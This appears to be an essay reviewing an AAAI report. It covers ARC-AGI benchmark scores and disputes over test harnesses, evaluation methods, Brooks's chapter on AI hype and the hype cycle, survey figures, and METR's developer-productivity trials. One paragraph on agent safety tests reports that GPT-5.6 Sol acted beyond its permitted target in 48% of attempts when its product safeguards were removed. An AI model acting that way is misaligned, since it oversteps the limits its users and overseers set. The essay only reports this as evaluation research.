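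Scores on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose within 18 months:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

People drew large conclusions from the low scores. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, used the result as evidence against artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving very soon. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concluded that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges. It still put LLMs below 20%, although ARC Prize had reported the 37.6% score the previous December.

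The high scores also need careful interpretation. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a third version, made up of small games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that gap came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test, so the gap is imperfect evidence for Myers's point that scores do not carry over to new domains.

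The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran the test with software that kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, and published the result as *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for every model keeps comparisons fair.

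The dispute mattered more in September, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both that score and the 62.7% the same model scored in the standard harness. The higher score came from a run with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. That run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Scores in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, while every setting scored at least 96.7% with the adapter.

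Both numbers are legitimate, because a researcher comparing models wants them all to have the same minimal setup, while a customer will use the model with the features its maker designed for it. But it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference between GPT-5.6's 7.8% and GPT-6's 99.9% to a better model. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in November also depended on the adapter.

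Results from smaller systems are also consistent with Myers's call for system-level evaluation. Frieder's agents used an openly available model on limited hardware with no internet access, and scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards. Frieder attributes these scores to many design and training choices rather than a single decisive component, so they reflect the performance of the whole system.

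Even a score of 100% has limited meaning. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels, which is a real achievement in learning unfamiliar rules. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not call the model AGI, and says the benchmark lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Progress on the recommendations

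Researchers have made the most progress on the science of evaluation that Myers asked for. Bean et al. and Zhu et al. each turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark developers. Applying the agent checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes a statistical approach. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together and be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities.

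Safety tests for agents now exist too. OpenAI built one that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it acts beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its released products, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is the kind of test Myers wanted, but OpenAI designed it, ran it on its own models and reported it in a product launch. A 0% rate is also more reassuring when it comes from more attempts. After 100 attempts without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3%.

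The weakest area of AI evaluation is the study of people using AI. *Reality Check* (2025) separates what a system can do, which benchmarks measure, from what happens when people and organisations use it. It found only fragmented methods for studying the second. This is partly because evaluation researchers work in separate groups. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* identifies six and attributes some of the disappointment with deployed systems to poor communication between them. ARC Prize's comparison of AI with about 500 members of the public is more careful than most, but it doesn't measure how people perform when they work with AI. The hospital would need a trial that gives some doctors the assistant and others only the records, then compares how many dangerous drug interactions each group misses.

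## The chapter on perception versus reality

Benchmark scores are one source of mistaken beliefs about AI, and they can lead people to overestimate or underestimate it. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, Rodney Brooks is concerned only with overestimation. He opens by asking how researchers should challenge exaggerated claims about AI and set realistic expectations, which assumes that people mostly believe too much.

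### Seventy years of bubbles

Brooks begins with the 1956 summer workshop that gave AI its name. He writes that AI has since been through several bubbles of hype, all of which burst. Funders then withdrew, sometimes from the whole field and sometimes from one branch, such as neural networks or robotics. Researchers call these collapses AI winters. Brooks cites the historian Thomas Haigh, who attributes the winter of the late 1980s to a bursting bubble.

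According to Brooks, AI hype used to stay mostly within conferences, papers and scientific magazines, but it now fills the mainstream press and social media, and governments have AI policies. Generative AI is the first encounter with AI for perhaps most people in the world, and Brooks thinks they have no means of judging the claims. The only systematic evidence he cites on public attitudes is a 2017 study of 30 years of perceptions of AI, co-written by panel member Eric Horvitz. The study found that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and that press coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. But optimistic coverage isn't necessarily exaggerated, and the study predates today's chatbots.

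Brooks also blames the word "AI". In a comparison he borrows from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a language has only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, rockets and container ships. Someone who reads that vehicles can now reach the Moon might think a bicycle can. Likewise, someone who reads that AI has passed a law exam might think AI can drive a truck. This is the best argument in the chapter because it explains how an accurate news story can leave people with a false belief.

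The history is a weaker guide to what will happen next. Brooks recalls in his August 2026 blog post, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, that neural networks took about sixty years to lead to LLMs and that people declared them dead many times along the way. A funding collapse shows that investors expected too much too soon, but it reveals little about what the technology will eventually do.

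### Is the hype cycle evidence?

For a general pattern, Brooks turns to the hype cycle, a curve that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. It has five stages:

1. a technology trigger, such as a breakthrough or a product launch;
2. a peak of inflated expectations;
3. a trough of disillusionment;
4. a slope of enlightenment, as people learn what the technology is good for;
5. a plateau of productivity.

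Brooks defended the curve in an email to Gizmodo, arguing that its "existence and accuracy over so many fields" is a reason for caution about predictions of what AI will do next.

The accuracy of Gartner's hype cycle is doubtful. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in the company's reports. They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, found little academic research on the subject. They also found a more basic problem, which is that it is unclear whether the height of the curve represents expectations or visibility. Researchers have used patents, media coverage and web searches as measures, and there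 is no reason to expect these to peak together. However, Shi and Herniman cite an analysis of several thousand statements and other events that shaped expectations of Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008. It found signs of a hype cycle in all three technologies it covered.

So expectations do sometimes rise and fall in this way. To show that they usually do, someone would have to choose a set of technologies before knowing how they turned out and count how many passed through each stage. Brooks's own examples suggest that many would never reach the last one. *Four Time Scales* describes blockchain and the metaverse as pretty much gone, and notes that every company formed to commercialise Hyperloop, a scheme for high-speed travel through tubes, has shut down. The curve does end in productivity rather than oblivion, as Gizmodo observes, but these technologies did not reach that stage.

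Gartner estimated in November 2024 that generative AI had just passed the peak of its Hype Cycle. By August 2025 it was in the trough, according to BigDATAwire (2025), and only 43% of organisations said their data was ready for AI. Gartner's summary of the latest cycle (2026) does not give generative AI a stage, but it describes concerns shifting from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth the money. AI agents are now at the peak. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* (2026) reports that 17% of organisations have deployed them and more than 60% expect to do so within two years. Gartner expects companies to cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027.

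Generative AI was in Gartner's "trough of disillusionment" in the same year that the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 37.6%. Gartner's stages describe the attitudes of organisations that buy technology, which can worsen while the technology improves.

### What 79% of respondents rejected

About 171 people, all of whom had chosen this theme, responded to the statement that the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of AI research and development. Of these, 47% disagreed and 32% strongly disagreed. The statement does not specify whose perception is meant, and it treats "AI" as one thing, which Brooks had just criticised. A respondent who thought the public expected household robots too soon would disagree with it, and so would one who thought the public underestimated how well AI writes software. Brooks nevertheless concluded that respondents felt the perception was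 "overblown".

The next question was a loaded one about how the mismatch hinders research. Of all respondents, 74% answered that hype drives research directions, 12% that theoretical research suffers, and 4% that fewer students are interested in academic research. These add up to 90%, but only 79% had said there was a mismatch. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11% named a harm from a mismatch they had not said existed.

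These answers give Brooks some support, because "hype" means exaggeration. At least 53% of respondents (79 + 74 − 100) both rejected the first statement and blamed hype in the second. A majority therefore probably had overestimation in mind, though it may have been well short of 79%.

Press coverage added errors. Gizmodo reported that 90% saw research being hindered and that "74% of that number" blamed hype, which would be only 67% of respondents. It also wrote that the 79% were judging "public perceptions", but the statement doesn't include the word "public".

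### Kautz's dissent

Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, who served on the panel with Brooks and chaired the chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo nearly the opposite. He said that most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers, underestimate the best AI systems. He thought perception lagged "about a year or two behind the technology". Gizmodo quoted no evidence from him for this.

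Both men could be right, because Kautz was talking about the best existing systems, while Brooks was mostly worried about predictions of what is coming "any second now". Someone who last tried a free chatbot in 2024 may badly underrate today's best models and still expect a robot to do the laundry by 2028.

### Machines that came late

Brooks's example of harmful hype is the self-driving truck. Social scientists had studied what other work truck drivers could find once they were displaced. The studies relied on forecasts that Brooks calls wildly optimistic, and no such trucks were in service by the predicted date. Within weeks of the chapter's publication, the company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston, but later in May 2025 it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Brooks's point about the forecasts holds, because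 a few trucks in Texas are too few to displace truck drivers as a profession.

On 1 January 2018 he also published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up pretty well and that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He had also given 2028 as the earliest date for a robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he wrote that nobody had solidly demonstrated even one of these tasks by mid-2026.

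Few commentators on AI let their predictions be checked in this way. But Brooks grades his own, and their format favours a sceptic. Most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he is counted as correct if the technology never arrives.

Brooks has a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but depend on hidden human help. Waymo is his main example. Its remote staff advise cars that get stuck, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked intersections. This dependence on people is a serious weakness and affects whether the business can make money. But Brooks had also predicted that no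 driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point in a major US city before 2032, and that prediction looks wrong to someone riding across San Francisco in a car with no driver.

### Abilities that came early

Software, by contrast, has advanced further than people expected. In November 2026 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that reports every five years, published its third assessment. Smith (2026) lists its main conclusions in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. One is that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be. Another is that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, which people had believed to be beyond its reach.

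The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) covers a yearly collection of AI data. According to the index, models outperform human baselines on competition-level mathematics and PhD-level science questions. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100%, though that test accepts some incorrect software fixes.

The AI100 panel was much less impressed by AI's economic results. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes the panel as writing that "AI is not yet paying its way." The panel could not see AI's impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. AI100 isn't fully independent of AAAI, since it grew out of AAAI's 2008–2009 panel, and Michael Wooldridge, AAAI's president-elect, chaired the 2026 study.

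In his blog post, Brooks tries to explain this combination of rapid progress and small returns by arguing that people confuse four speeds. He says a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype spreads within months. Software typically takes twenty years or more to reach mass use, and reshaping an economy takes over fifty. When a reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, Brooks replied that everyone makes the mistake of thinking "this time is different".

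The reader had a point about chatbots. Wooldridge noted that general-purpose AI tools had gone from speculation in 2021 to everyday use by millions of people, far faster than Brooks's twenty years. Agents inside organisations, at 17%, are spreading more slowly, possibly because anyone can open a chatbot, while a company that wants an agent to handle its invoices has to change how it processes them.

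### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about tools they use every day. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers tasks from their own projects, allowing AI on some and forbidding it on others. As Simon Willison reported on his weblog, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but they estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The sample was small, but the trial is better evidence of overestimation than AAAI's survey because METR could compare the developers' estimates with their actual speed.

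METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, but the results became unreliable because many developers refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI (METR, 2026). Some left out tasks that they expected AI to speed up, and many ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless concluded that newer models do speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data suggest. The claim of a larger speedup assumes that developers correctly judged where AI would help them most, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt.

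Posts claimed that the new study had found an 18% productivity boost, but Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had not said so. The opposite error is to keep quoting the 19% slowdown as if it described current tools, which is the lag Kautz was talking about.

### What opinion surveys measure

Surveys of the public mostly measure attitudes, so they are of limited help here. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* describes Pew's 2025 comparison of 1,013 AI experts with 5,410 US adults. It reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. These answers don't show how capable people think AI is, since a person may be gloomy about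 it because it seems useless or because it seems good enough to take their job.

Later figures have the same limitation. In the AI Index, according to The Decoder, 73% of experts but 23% of the public were positive about AI's effect on jobs. Those numbers probably come from the same Pew survey, so they don't independently confirm it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also includes Ipsos polls that asked people whether they had a good understanding of what AI is, which measures confidence more than knowledge.

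A British survey of 3,513 adults came closer to testing knowledge. It found that 61% had heard of LLMs, but only 18% knew that AI could be used to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. This fits the comparison with vehicles, since people know about some kinds of AI and not others. To find out whether the public overrates AI, pollsters would need to ask whether a particular system can do a particular task, and then test the system on that task.

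### The five proposals

AAAI also asked respondents about five initiatives that the community could run. All five had majority support, and something similar to each already exists.

| Proposal | Support | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Educate the public, press and investors about the variety of AI techniques | 87% | AIhub, a website that AAAI supports |
| Fact-check claims about AI | 78% | Corrections by individuals, such as Bowley |
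| Hold public debates and share the videos | 74% | AIhub's video panels |
| Rate the maturity of AI at several tasks every year | 61% | Stanford HAI's AI Index |
| Keep a repository of predictions and check them regularly | 59% | Brooks's scorecard |

The chapter gives the last figure as 59%, but the 40% who agreed and the 29% who strongly agreed add up to 69%. If those two numbers are right, the least popular proposal was the maturity rating, not the repository.

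Education won the most support, but a lack of knowledge may not be why people distrust AI. Roshni Modhvadia, who co-wrote the British survey, told Communications of the ACM that AI researchers tend to blame the public's lack of trust on low AI literacy. The survey suggested that people understand what AI might mean for society without knowing the technical details. Lessons on the variety of AI techniques could clear up the confusion over the word "AI", but they wouldn't necessarily change how people feel about the technology.

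The video panels seem closest to what survey respondents were asked about. In January 2026, AIhub published one on this chapter with Brooks, Thomas Dietterich, Gary Marcus and Peter Stone, moderated by Francesca Rossi. Smith presents the series as part of the AAAI report project, not as a response to the survey. Kautz, who could have debated Brooks, was not on the panel.

An annual rating would have trouble keeping up with AI. The AI100 panel warned that its own report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Predictions with specific dates don't have this problem, because they are meant to be checked later. A repository of them could count underestimates as well as overestimates, but it would need plenty of forecasts that something will happen by a certain year, in addition to the kind Brooks prefers, which say that something won't happen before a certain year.
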